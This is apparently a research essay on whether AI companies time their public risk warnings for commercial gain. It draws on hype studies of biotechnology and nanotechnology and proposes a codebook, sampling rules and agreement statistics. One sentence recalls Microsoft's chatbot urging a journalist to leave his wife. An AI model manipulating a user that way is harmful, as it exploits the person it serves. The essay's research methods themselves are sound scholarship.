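Everyone agreed that the optimism had been a mistake, but they disagreed on whether the mistake was about to be repeated with stem cells. A kidney surgeon thought not, because putting a pig's kidney into a person is "an unnatural thing to do" and growing human cells is not. A biotechnology researcher expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls" and blamed the search for funding, saying "the pressure is to hype".

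Brown and Michael's explanation draws on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of a certainty trough. The people who produce knowledge are uncertain about it because they see how messy laboratory work is, while people who only use it are more confident. Outsiders and competitors are also uncertain, for different reasons. As producers of knowledge, the xenotransplantation scientists should have been uncertain, but they made strong claims in public. Brown and Michael think such a scientist is both a researcher and an entrepreneur, and moves between these roles without necessarily feeling any contradiction.

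If Brown and Michael are right, a gap between what AI executives say privately and publicly is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems. An executive who sounds frightened on stage and relaxed in an email might be lying on stage, but scientists who were not consciously lying showed a similar gap. However, Brown and Michael base this on what they call a "small fieldwork snapshot", and they did not compare any individual scientist's private doubts with that scientist's public claims.

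Brown and Michael are more critical of who bears the losses. Entrepreneurs can profit as soon as a share price rises, while investors, patients and policymakers bear most of the losses if the promise later fails. By then the entrepreneurs may have moved on to the next speculative field. Brown and Michael conclude that the market does little to restrain exaggeration. They did not measure share prices, although biotechnology has many examples to study, such as the jump in the drug developer EntreMed's shares after a newspaper story in 1998.

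The anthropologist Mike Fortun followed deCODE Genetics in *Promising Genomics* (2008). Kári Stefánsson founded the company in Iceland in 1996 to look for the genes behind common diseases, using Icelanders' DNA, family trees and medical records. In December 1998 the Icelandic parliament passed a law that allowed a private licensee to build a national database of health records, and deCODE received the licence. The company told Icelanders to expect skilled jobs and better medicine, and its partner, the Swiss drug maker Roche, offered them free access to any drugs from the joint research. Meanwhile, deCODE was telling investors how valuable the same records would be.

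Many Icelanders belonged to both audiences, because they bought shares privately before deCODE listed in New York in July 2000. The company never built the database and filed for bankruptcy in 2009, but its scientists found many genetic variants linked to disease, and the American company Amgen bought the business in 2012. Fortun focuses on statements such as the "forward-looking statements" in a company's legal filings, which are forecasts that were neither true nor false when written. He does not sort deCODE's promises into honest and dishonest ones.

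A public warning's purpose is hard to identify from its audience. An essay about losing control of AI reaches voters, officials, possible recruits and shareholders at the same time, and its writer knows that. The audience helps identify the purpose only when a company tells one group something it does not tell the others.

Paul Nightingale and Paul Martin's *The Myth of the Biotech Revolution* (2004) tested whether biotechnology was transforming the discovery of medicines, as academics, consultants, companies and governments had all accepted. They compared several measures of the industry's output with its spending on research, and found that output had not kept pace. They concluded that biotechnology was spreading slowly and incrementally, as earlier technologies had, and that many expectations were "wildly optimistic".

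Their criticism was mainly about the speed of change. Drugs made with biotechnology have since become some of the best-selling medicines in the world, so a promise of revolution made in 1990 looked wrong in 2004 and much less wrong in 2020. Disappointment at one date does not settle whether the original claim was false, and it is even weaker evidence about whether the speaker believed it. Brown wrote elsewhere that people who study or work in the life sciences feel caught in "cycles of hype and disappointment", and that this picture may itself be an exaggeration.

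### The grey goo scare

Promoters of xenotransplantation raised hopes for it, and the main fear, that animal diseases would jump to human patients, was a problem for them. Nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, is closer to AI because both the hopes and the fears came from the same book.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986) the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build almost anything by placing molecules one at a time. He also warned that if such machines could copy themselves, and escaped, they might turn the living world into what he called grey goo. Selin (2006) writes that the field was "saturated in futuristic promises and threats" from the beginning. In a later article, she traces how nanotechnology's most fantastic claims helped make it a legitimate subject, and how scientists and funders then shifted the word's meaning back towards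 things they could make.

Borup and Konrad gave a rather different account in 2004. They described nanotechnology as an umbrella term that had brought together existing work in physics, chemistry and biochemistry, with "golden" promises that attracted research funds. They said threats and risks had so far played only a minor part. The two accounts can both be right if they concern different people. Futurists and their readers worried about grey goo, while the researchers who applied for grants mostly talked about better materials and medicines.

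The dates suggest that the second group wanted to distance itself from the first. President Clinton announced a national nanotechnology initiative in January 2000. That April, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* that brought grey goo to a wide audience and proposed abandoning some lines of research. By 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation, was calling for a moratorium on some nanotechnology, and British newspapers were reporting that Prince Charles was worried.

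Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, disowned the scenario most angrily. In an exchange of letters published in December 2003, he argued that Drexler's machines were impossible and told Drexler that he and the people around him had "scared our children". That month President Bush signed a law authorising $3.7 billion of federal spending on nanotechnology over four years. In 2004 Drexler told the journal *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". He and Chris Phoenix published a paper that year arguing that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming machines that copied themselves.

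American federal spending on the initiative roughly doubled between 2001 and 2004, while the scare was at its height, so the fear did not drive funders away. But the people who depended on the money treated the fear as a threat, and called the scenario impossible while Congress was deciding how much to spend. These dates don't show whether the budget would have been larger or smaller without the scare. In *Nano-Hype* (2005), the communication scholar David Berube found exaggeration among officials, business promoters, futurists and campaigners. The promoters' exaggerations included talk of a trillion-dollar market by 2015, and such promises are a more conventional way to seek money than warnings of disaster.

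Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of technology and an early figure in the sociology of expectations, observed in 2006 that people described nanotechnology as revolutionary and as covering a huge range of research when they were making promises, but as nothing very new when somebody raised risks. Brown and Michael describe a similar choice in xenotransplantation, which can sound exotic and alarming or like a modest step beyond the pig heart valves that surgeons had used for years.

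Nanotechnology's promoters reassured the public, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic say that both the benefits and the dangers of AI will be revolutionary. By comparison, this is strange behaviour for companies seeking money. They may have discovered that frightening people helps them sell, or they may be worried. Nanotechnology's promoters had much less reason to worry, since many of them thought grey goo was physically impossible. This may explain their reassurances, and it makes them a poor guide to what a frightened promoter would do.

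### The trouble with the hype cycle

Many people get their idea of how hype develops from the "hype cycle" charts that the consulting firm Gartner has published since 1995. In these charts, a technology attracts attention, climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and then gradually recovers until it is in ordinary use. If technologies reliably followed this curve, an investigator could use it to predict when companies would make their most dramatic statements.

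The curve is what Rip called a folk theory, a story that people in the business tell each other and find useful, rather than a law. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, cites critics who think the curve is inaccurate, too simple and misleading to decision-makers. Brown and Michael had already found that the general idea relies on circular reasoning. People often say a technology is at an early stage because expectations are high, then explain the high expectations by saying it is at an early stage. This argument would fit any technology.

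Ruef and Markard (2010) studied stationary fuel cells, which can supply buildings with heat and electricity. Newspaper attention rose and then collapsed, and hopes for particular products fell with it, but belief in the general promise of fuel cells survived, as did much of the development work. They distinguished expectations about a specific project, which change quickly, from expectations about a whole field, which last longer, and from broad ideas of the technology's place in society, which last longest.

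Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than other superconductors need. They found that patterns of attention differed greatly, and that how well a field coped with disappointment depended on how its expectations at the different levels fitted together. Belsunces Gonçalves concludes from their work that a technology with many vague uses recovers more easily than one with a single narrow purpose, because its promoters can change the promise.

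The distinction between levels is more useful than the curve for studying warnings. "This model can find flaws in widely used software" is a specific warning and should come and go with the model. "AI may soon improve itself" is a warning about the field. "Humanity may lose control of its future" is a warning about society, and someone who believes it could say it at any time. Sorting warnings by level would show which ones a launch can explain.

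### From ChatGPT to "deep hype"

Researchers in hype studies have begun to apply these ideas to AI. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) reconstructed how ChatGPT became a sensation between November 2022 and August 2024. He read the websites of six chatbots, including older versions from the Internet Archive, along with public statements by 17 prominent people and 86 articles from *The New York Times*. He grouped the recurring metaphors and stories he found into four building blocks.

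OpenAI invited people to "ask me anything", which made a program that predicts text look like a source of knowledge. Uncanny episodes followed, such as the night Microsoft's chatbot urged a journalist to leave his wife. The press covered the competition between companies as a battle. Finally, public discussion turned to apocalypse or salvation, with the open letter on pausing AI and the statement on extinction. Bareis says this last stage brought the frenzy to its peak and crowded out questions about who owns the data and the infrastructure. He adds that none of the companies paused.

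Some of his evidence supports the collective view of hype better than the accusation against executives. He found that the *Times* used the language of battle more than the chief executives did. Sundar Pichai of Google told the *Times* that he sometimes worried when people used the word "race". Finding this difference required comparing executives' statements with headlines, since the headlines alone would have suggested that Pichai favoured the metaphor.

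Bareis makes a claim about motive that his material cannot support. He argues that the people who drive hype, whom he calls hypers, are opportunists who don't care whether what they say is true, rather than deliberate liars. This idea, which he borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, is useful because it adds a possibility between sincere belief and deliberate deceit. But published statements cannot show indifference to the truth. To detect it, one would have to see whether a speaker's warnings change with the evidence or with the audience.

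Bareis's list of 17 people would not help with that either. It includes Altman and Musk, who had companies to promote, but also Hinton and Bengio, who had spent their careers mainly as scientists and were not selling a chatbot. The sample leaves out Dario Amodei and Anthropic's Claude, although Anthropic is the company critics accuse most often. Bareis acknowledges that he did not look at investments or share prices, so the study cannot show whether the apocalyptic stage brought in any money. The crowding out is his interpretation, and Hoes and Gilardi did not find it in experiments that tested something close to it on members of the public.

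Another problem is that Bareis defines hype as exaggerated and implausible, so anyone who uses the word in his sense has already decided that the claim is wrong. In 2024 many readers would have agreed that the companies' larger forecasts were hype in this sense. That was harder to accept by June 2026, when Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. The older sociologists avoided this problem by studying promises without first deciding which ones were false.

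Bareis proposes denying hypers a platform, because even criticism gives them the attention they depend on. Lee Vinsel makes a similar complaint about criti-hype. However, Bareis does not weigh the harm of ignoring a warning that turns out to be right.

Belsunces Gonçalves, who helped found the same research group, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a person can, has produced "deep hype". Ordinary hype, such as that of the British company that expected xenotransplantation trials in 1996, runs out when the promised date arrives. Deep hype concerns the transformation of civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check it now and it can keep attracting money and attention for years.

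The idea fits some AI warnings but not others. "AI could one day end humanity" has no date, so the passage of time can't disprove it. But Clark's forecast about a model training its successor has a deadline, so people can check in 2029 whether it happened, though a single outcome won't show whether his odds were right. If vagueness makes a claim commercially useful, a company motivated by money should prefer undated warnings. Researchers could count how often each company attaches a date to its warnings.

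Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. The papers also said little about the institutions, infrastructure and companies that the futures they describe would depend on. The review argues that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. It drew on a September 2024 search of two academic databases and left out blogs and books, where much of the debate happens. Its findings therefore apply to academic papers and leave open how good the companies' own evidence is.

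### Reading AI warnings with these tools

The best-supported lesson from this research is that people can benefit from a claim they make about the future without having planned to. An investigator can trace such a benefit from an AI warning as van Lente would, by finding out who took up the warning, what requirement they turned it into, and which company was best placed to meet that requirement. The investigator could start with how politicians, including von der Leyen, used the 2023 extinction statement.

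Researchers testing for strategic timing should examine journalists' behavior as closely as executives'. A reporter covering a company's share offering has a reason to quote its most alarming sentence that week, even if an executive has said the same thing many times before. A burst of coverage can therefore make an ordinary month look like a campaign. To avoid this error, researchers should date the original statements, not the articles about them.

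The comparison with earlier technologies is limited in two ways. First, Brown and Michael focused on promises about products that did not yet exist, when a company had little else to show investors. OpenAI and Anthropic have paying customers and large revenues, so they depend less on stories about the future, although they still need enormous sums from people who believe those stories. Second, people seeking money for xenotransplantation and nanotechnology mostly played down the danger. The older cases described here include many in which hope attracted funding, but none in which a company raised money by frightening people about its own product. Whether that works has to be tested against the AI companies' own record.

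The xenotransplantation interviews come closest to showing intent, because scientists said openly that the need for money drove the hype, though most of them were talking about other people. *The rise and fall of promises* (2025), a study of overpromising in nanoscience, says that methods for identifying and monitoring promises are still scarce. It took a criminal trial, with internal documents and sworn witnesses, to establish that the founder of Theranos, a blood-testing company the study mentions, had deceived her investors.

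## Collecting and coding what AI companies say about risk

Researchers studying OpenAI and Anthropic can't force people to hand over documents and testify, as prosecutors in the Theranos case could, so they mostly have to rely on what the companies say in public. So far, both sides of the argument have picked their own examples. A fair test needs statements collected by fixed rules, before the collector knows which side they will help.

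### Which statements to collect

The collection should include everything the companies and their leaders said in public about AI between two dates, whether or not it contains a warning. A company that publishes twice as much in the month of a model launch will probably issue more warnings that month too, even if its tone has not changed. Researchers can detect this only if they also count statements without warnings. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) examined 424 web articles and 180 publications from OpenAI and found that language about safety and risk in the web articles rose sharply after 2022 and peaked in 2024. Because the study covers one company, it can't show whether the change was specific to OpenAI or industry-wide.

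The collection needs companies that seldom warn about risk, such as Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If all of them talk more about cyberattacks in the same week, they are probably reacting to a shared event, such as a major attack or a hearing in Congress. If only the company closing a funding round does so, that is some evidence that companies time their warnings as marketing.

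Researchers also have to decide who speaks for a company. A workable rule counts official documents and accounts, as well as statements by the founders, the chief executive, and the heads of research, safety and policy while they hold those posts. This rule includes the reply that Anthropic's head of alignment science posted to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, but not the resignation itself.

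Different sources need different dating rules.

| Source | Where to find it | Date to record | Who chooses the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| News posts | Company website and archived copies | First appearance online | The company |
| Safety reports | Company website and archived copies | First version, with each later version listed separately | The company, usually by choosing the launch date |
| Leaders' essays | Personal and company websites | First appearance online | The author |
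| Interviews | Full recording or transcript | Day of recording and day of publication | The outlet and the company together |
| Testimony | Records of the legislature | Day of the hearing | Legislators |
| Social media | The platform and archived copies | Time of posting, in one time zone for everybody | The author |
| Legal filings | EDGAR, the SEC's public database | Day of filing | The law for regular reports, the company for a share sale |

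The last column matters because a company can time a statement strategically only if it chose the date. An executive who warns senators about AI at a hearing probably didn't choose when it was held. Researchers should therefore separately test the statements whose dates a company controlled. Legal filings are also incomplete, because a company normally files no regular reports until it sells shares to the public. This leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the centre of the accusation, for nearly all of their history.

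### Counting each warning once

A reasonable compromise between counting sentences and counting documents is to code passages and then analyse statements. A passage is a sentence that mentions a harm, together with the sentences on either side. A statement is everything one speaker publishes on one occasion, and it takes its severity from its most severe passage. If researchers counted every sentence, safety reports that run to hundreds of pages would far outweigh one-sentence social media posts, while counting every document would give a passing remark the same weight as an essay on extinction.

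Companies also repeat the same warning. An essay, a summary of it on social media and three interviews about it in the same week may all come from one decision to speak, and counting them as five warnings would make one event look like a cluster. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with duplicate reports of AI incidents. They told their coders to keep records separate when unsure, because a wrong merger loses an incident, while a missed one only leaves a duplicate. Duplicates distort a study of timing more, because they fall close together and look like a campaign. Researchers studying warnings should therefore merge when unsure, then repeat the analysis with the unmerged list to see whether the result holds.

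Each statement should be dated to the day its words first became public. Companies sometimes change the date on a page when they update it, and they sometimes delete pages. The earliest copy saved by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of websites, shows that a page existed by that day, and an earlier copy of the company's news index without the page shows when it did not yet exist. If those two copies are three weeks apart, the date should be recorded as a three-week range. Some pages will be lost. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of AI companies' safety policies, could not recover three versions known to have existed. Lost pages should stay on the list and count as missing, because a company may be more likely to remove a statement that embarrassed it.

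When researchers can date a warning only approximately, it is safer to run the analysis with the earliest possible date and again with the latest than to choose a single date. Allmendinger and colleagues used the first day of the month for incidents that they could date only to a month. This did little harm in a study that compared incidents with annual and quarterly filings. In a study of whether warnings fall within a week of a funding round, the same rule would cluster warnings on the first of the month and could create a pattern or hide one.

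### Why newspaper samples favour the accusation

Searching newspapers is the easiest way to collect warnings, but it makes the accusation look truer than it is, because journalists pay more attention to a company when it is raising money or launching a product.

Suppose a company issues 100 warnings on random dates, and 64 of them fall near a commercial event because such events are so common. If newspapers report half of those 64 and a quarter of the other 36, a newspaper archive will contain 32 + 9 = 41 warnings, 78 per cent of them near an event. That is close to the 80 per cent used for marketing-driven warnings in the earlier example of likelihood ratios, even though this company chose its dates at random.

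Those reporting rates are invented, but the press does select heavily in other fields. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* found that newspapers covered 13.1 per cent of the first studies to report a link, such as one between a gene and a disease, but only 2.4 per cent of the studies that followed. If journalists treat warnings the same way, they would report an executive's first warning about losing control of AI but not the tenth, unless something else had made the company newsworthy that week. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found that news coverage of AI spiked around technical breakthroughs and policy debates.

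Interviews always carry some of this bias, because they happen only if an outlet wants them. Researchers should analyse them separately from the company's own publications. A pattern that appears in interviews but not in those publications may come from journalists' interests.

### A codebook for risk warnings

Coders first decide whether a text warns of serious harm from AI. A danger to the company's profits does not count, and neither does a summary of somebody else's fears unless the speaker endorses them. A forecast of what AI will be able to do counts only if it names a harm, so Jack Clark's forecast about a model training its successor is not a warning unless the surrounding text describes a danger.

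Coders then fill in these fields. For texts without a warning, they fill in only those on capability claims, policy requests and product mentions, so that researchers can compare texts with and without warnings.

| Field | Values | Rule for close calls |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Loss of control; weapons; cyberattacks; jobs and inequality; discrimination, privacy or surveillance; false information and manipulation; concentration of power; other | Choose every kind the speaker names and mark the main one. If people misuse the system, choose what they use it for. If it acts against its users' wishes, choose loss of control |
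| Severity | 1: harm to individuals. 2: harm to a large group or an industry. 3: national or global disaster. 4: human extinction or humanity losing control of AI | Record the worst outcome the speaker calls possible, however unlikely it seems to you |
| Certainty | Might or could; probably; will | Follow the speaker's wording or stated odds |
| Time horizon | Now; within two years; two to ten years; later; "soon" without a date; no indication | Date the harm, not the ability that might lead to it |
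| Whose AI | A named model of the company's; its models in general; a rival's; AI in general | Choose all that apply and mark the main one |
| Capability claim | None; AI in general is powerful; the company's own AI is powerful | A danger can also be a capability claim. "Our model can break into most networks" gets both codes |
| Policy request | None; a general call for rules; a particular law or measure; opposition to a rule | A promise about the company's own conduct is not a request |
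| Product mention | None; names a product; tells readers how to buy or try it | The company's name alone does not count |
| New evidence | None; evidence already public; a new result or incident | The text must give a detail that would not fit any other company's warning |

Certainty needs its own field because people easily drop hedges when they repeat a claim, as AFP did when it left out the "may" in OpenAI's forecast for March 2028. The scale shortens one that Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) used for medical claims in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. Its seven levels ran from no statement at all, through "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", to "drinking wine increases cancer risk".

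The rule for new evidence draws on *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026), which studied 9,821 annual reports of British listed companies and classed a passage as boilerplate if it could appear unchanged in almost any report. In 2025, 41.2 per cent of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3 per cent had risk passages that were mostly specific about how the risk arises and what the company was doing about it. A simple count of AI companies' warnings might also be mostly sentences that anyone could have written on any day.

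Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June paper on self-improvement, shows how the fields work together. Its main harm is loss of control, at severity 4, with the certainty "might" and no date for the harm. It discusses both Claude and AI in general, and its proposal for an optional pause is a policy request. Its figure for how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes is a capability claim about the company's own product and, if nobody had published it before, also new evidence. That figure therefore fits both investor appeal and a response to new evidence. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using the codes for a single text, but with hundreds of coded texts they can see, for instance, whether capability claims appear more often in the weeks before a funding round.

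### Hiding the company and the date

A coder who knows that a statement came out five days before a share sale may read it as more alarming or more like a sales pitch. The result would then partly reflect what the coder already thought of the accusation. Before coding starts, someone else should remove the dates and replace the names of companies, people and products with neutral labels. Bruinsma and colleagues did part of this in their study of Swedish opinion articles about AI, removing the writers' names and affiliations from each text before coding.

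Many coders will recognise a famous statement, such as the one-sentence warning about extinction, even after researchers remove identifying details. Researchers can ask coders to guess the company and year of each text, then check whether the results change when they drop the texts that coders guessed correctly. A language model has probably read far more of these statements than any human coder, so removing these details may hide less from it.

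Coders cannot fill in the field for new evidence without knowing the date, which is hidden from them. They should record only whether the text presents a specific result or incident, and someone with access to the dates should check separately whether it had already appeared elsewhere.

Before coding the sample, coders should try the codebook on about fifty statements from outside it, compare answers and rewrite the rules that confused them. After that the rules should not change, because a researcher who adjusts the definition of a warning after seeing the dates has the same freedom to find a pattern as one who picks the time window after seeing them.

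### Word lists, people and language models

Searching for a list of words takes little effort, and anyone can repeat it. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 American company filings for terms such as "machine learning" and got over 110,000 matches. They checked a random 385 by hand and found only two that were not about AI. This check estimates precision, the share of matches that are about AI, but not recall, the share of relevant passages that the search found.

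Finding the word "AI" is much easier than finding a warning. A search for likely words such as "safety" and "risk" would pick up "We take safety and risk very seriously", which warns of nothing, and miss "nobody may be able to switch it off". The Financial Times's word counts of AI companies' statements are therefore better at showing broad shifts in vocabulary than at identifying individual warnings. Even for simple topics, a word search returns many irrelevant results. Bruinsma and colleagues found 318 Swedish opinion articles that mentioned AI, but when they read them, only 74 were really about it.

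Human coders understand context but are slow. Sumner and colleagues spent three to four hours on each of 462 press releases, together with its scientific paper and news stories, or about 1,400 to 1,800 hours in total. Coders also get tired, and the way they interpret a rule can drift over several months. Giving them the texts in random order stops this drift from looking like a change in the companies' behaviour.

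Language models have quickly become much better at coding text. Bruinsma and colleagues briefly tried one in 2024 and found its judgments about risk unreliable, but by late 2026 Allmendinger and colleagues reported near-human results from newer models. The models are still weaker on rare categories. Jaworski and Sutton used a word list to find passages about AI and then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label them. On 474 passages that a person had also labelled, 82 per cent of the model's AI risk labels were correct, and it found 97 per cent of the passages it should have marked as AI risk. But it also marked 40 passages as describing harm that AI had already done, and all 40 labels were wrong. Jaworski and Sutton then checked every such label by hand and found that only seven reports in the whole collection disclosed a harm.

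Warnings of extinction may be rare in company statements, so researchers should read every one that a model finds. They should also read a random sample of the texts in which the model found none, to check for warnings it missed.

Another weakness of Jaworski and Sutton's test is that one person labelled the passages and then rechecked those the model had labelled differently. This corrects the person's slips but misses any mistake the model also made, and seeing the model's label may sway the person towards it. Human coders should finish labelling before they see the model's labels.

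A sensible approach is to discard plainly irrelevant texts with a broad word list, code the rest with a language model, and have two people independently code a random sample of several hundred. Comparing their codes with the model's then shows how far to trust the model on each field.

### Cohen's kappa, step by step

Suppose two coders read the same 100 statements and mark each as a warning or not. They will sometimes agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa measures how much they agree beyond what chance would produce.

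| | Coder B: warning | Coder B: not a warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: warning | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Coder A: not a warning | 7 | 45 | 52 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 45 = 85 statements, or 85 per cent. Coder A calls 48 per cent of the statements warnings and coder B calls 47 per cent. If each had handed out labels at those rates without reading anything, both would say "warning" 0.48 × 0.47 = 22.6 per cent of the time and both would say "not a warning" 0.52 × 0.53 = 27.6 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 50.1 per cent. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

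κ = (0.85 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) ≈ 0.70

A widely used scale calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial agreement and anything higher almost perfect.

The same 85 per cent agreement can be much less impressive when warnings are rare. Suppose the coders still disagree on 15 statements, 8 one way and 7 the other, but both find a warning in only 3 statements and both find none in the other 82. Chance agreement rises to 81.2 per cent, because two people who nearly always say "no" will nearly always agree, and kappa falls to about 0.20. Researchers should therefore report kappa for each field alongside percentage agreement. For an ordered scale such as severity, they should use weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between 3 and 4 as less serious than one between 1 and 4.

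A third coder who doesn't know the company or the date can settle the 15 disputed statements. Researchers can also run the timing analysis twice, once with only the 40 warnings both coders marked and once with all 55 that either marked, to check whether the result depends on borderline cases.

Kappa measures agreement, not accuracy, so two coders who share a misunderstanding can still score perfectly. Random coding mistakes tend to make any real connection between warnings and commercial events harder to detect. If kappa is low and the timing test finds no connection, the test may have missed one, so the result doesn't clear the companies.

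### Comparing claims with their sources

Calling a statement exaggerated requires something to compare it with. In *Do the print media "hype" genetic research?*, Bubela and Caulfield (2004) compared 627 newspaper stories about genetic discoveries with the 111 scientific papers behind them. Three coders with scientific backgrounds judged whether each story claimed more than its paper did. Most did not, and the coders rated 11 per cent as moderately or highly exaggerated. When the same two researchers studied the headlines, the figure was 21 per cent. All three coders read a random sample of 84 items, and their agreement scores, on a measure similar to kappa, were above 0.75.

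Their coders also recorded whether the stories and papers mentioned benefits and risks. About 97 per cent of the stories mentioned benefits and 15 per cent mentioned risks, compared with 98 and 5 per cent of the papers. Newspapers were repeating the scientists' optimism more than adding their own. But every paper in the sample had received press coverage, so the study could not show whether exaggeration had helped the papers get it.

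Sumner and colleagues started a step earlier, by collecting all 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, including those that no newspaper used. They found the scientific paper behind each release and the 668 news stories that followed, and coded all three kinds of document the same way. They looked for advice to readers that went beyond the paper, causal claims based on correlations, and conclusions about people based on studies of animals or cells. Two coders independently read 27 per cent of the releases and papers and 21 per cent of the stories, and agreed 91 per cent of the time, with an average kappa of 0.88.

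Between 33 and 40 per cent of the press releases exaggerated, depending on the type of claim. When a release exaggerated its advice, 58 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with 17 per cent when the release did not. The figures were 81 and 18 per cent for claims about cause and effect, and 86 and 10 per cent for conclusions about people. Sumner and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, and that something in the paper itself could have led both the press officer and the journalist to the same exaggeration. Still, it suggests that much of the exaggeration readers blame on journalists was already in the press release.

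The researchers expected exaggerated press releases to win more coverage but found little sign that they did. Newspapers picked up 59 per cent of the releases with exaggerated advice and 52 per cent of the others. The margin of error ranged from a 6-point advantage for the cautious releases to a 21-point advantage for the exaggerated ones, so exaggeration may still help. The result is a reason not to assume that alarming language wins more coverage, although a university announcing research on diet has different readers from a company about to sell shares.

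The design transfers well to AI. The safety report, with its test results, corresponds to the scientific paper, and a chief executive's interview or launch post about the same model corresponds to the press release. The newspaper story is the last step in both. Coders can apply the severity and certainty fields to each document and find the step at which "might" became "will". The source itself may be exaggerated, a flaw Sumner and colleagues also admit in their comparison, and an interview could match OpenAI's selective report on GPT-4 exactly and still mislead.

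AI companies could also change how they talk about risk once they know that researchers are coding their statements and can read the published codebook. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported that press releases contained fewer overstatements of cause after the academic study appeared. Researchers who plan to follow future statements can deposit the codebook in a public registry, which records the date, and keep it sealed until they finish.

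### Nine thousand incidents, and coders made by Anthropic

Allmendinger and colleagues used language models to do this kind of work at a larger scale. To test whether companies had told investors about a type of risk before it caused harm, they collected 9,001 incidents in which AI caused harm, recorded in three public databases between 2016 and September 2026, and 18,229 SEC filings from 328 of the companies involved. They assigned each incident and filing one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, so that they could match the two.

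Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did all the coding. It had to copy a supporting quotation from the source for each label, and a label failed if its quotation did not appear in the text. It could use only the documents it was given and had to answer "unknown" when they did not settle the question. These rules would also suit a study of warnings, since anyone can check a quotation.

The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently coded a tenth of the incidents. Over three runs, its kappa with Opus was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk, 0.76 to 0.83 for who was harmed, 0.86 to 0.92 for the organisation that built the system, and 0.66 to 0.84 for the organisation using it. A human coder labelled 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings, and agreed with Opus at 0.92 on the incidents and 0.89 on the passages.

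For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67 per cent of system failures, in which AI makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They did so for only 2 per cent of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information and the concentration of power. Companies have to disclose risks that matter to investors, and a harm spread across the public may never cost the company anything. A company that warns about harms to society in speeches but leaves them out of its filings may therefore be following the disclosure rules rather than contradicting itself.

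The size of that gap depended on the codebook. When Allmendinger and colleagues replaced the 24 types with seven broad ones, the share of social system harms missing from the filings fell from 98 to 58 per cent. The broad categories grouped harm to public information with ordinary chatbot errors, so a company that mentioned only the errors was counted as mentioning both. Researchers studying warnings would risk the same miscount if they put job losses and human extinction in a single category called "AI risk".

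Another problem is that Anthropic makes both models that did the coding, and a third Claude model helped check whether the matches between incidents and filings made sense. Models from the same developer may share biases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent coders. The human coder provides stronger evidence but labelled only 100 items of each kind. The conflict of interest was modest because the study excluded private companies, including Anthropic, though it did include Alphabet, which competes with Anthropic and owns a stake in it. The researchers disclosed how they used the models and released their instructions, so anyone can repeat the coding with other models.

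If Claude codes the passages in a study of whether Anthropic times its warnings for profit, it will be judging its own maker. It could be biased for or against Anthropic even if nobody there intended it, and a high kappa between Claude and human coders would not rule this out. Suppose the humans find a capability claim in 50 of 100 Anthropic passages and 50 of 100 OpenAI passages. Claude agrees with them on every OpenAI passage but misses 10 of the claims in Anthropic's. They agree on 190 of the 200 passages, for a kappa of 0.90, but Claude has undercounted Anthropic's capability claims by a fifth, which makes the company look less promotional than it is.

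Researchers should therefore report agreement separately for each company. They can also test for favouritism by giving a model the same passage twice, once with Anthropic's name in it and once with OpenAI's, and counting how often the codes change. Using OpenAI's models instead would only reverse the problem, since OpenAI is both a rival and a defendant. Researchers would do better to use models from several developers, including at least one open-weight model from a company outside the study, so that others can rerun the same version years later. When the models disagree about a statement, people who don't know which company made it should decide the code.

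## Testing whether warnings cluster around commercial events

Anthropic published its paper on self-improving AI three days after announcing its draft share filing, and critics treated the short gap as evidence of strategic timing. Whether three days is unusually short depends on the usual gap between warnings and commercial events, which most arguments about timing don't consider. Fast-growing companies launch models, raise money and submit filings so often that almost any date is close to a commercial event. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies also released new flagship models in the same fortnight as the warnings and the filings. Either company would have struggled to publish a warning that month well away from any commercial event.

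### How much of the calendar is near an event

Chance coverage is the share of all dates that fall near a commercial event, so it is also the rate at which randomly dated warnings would look strategically timed. It is easy to estimate.

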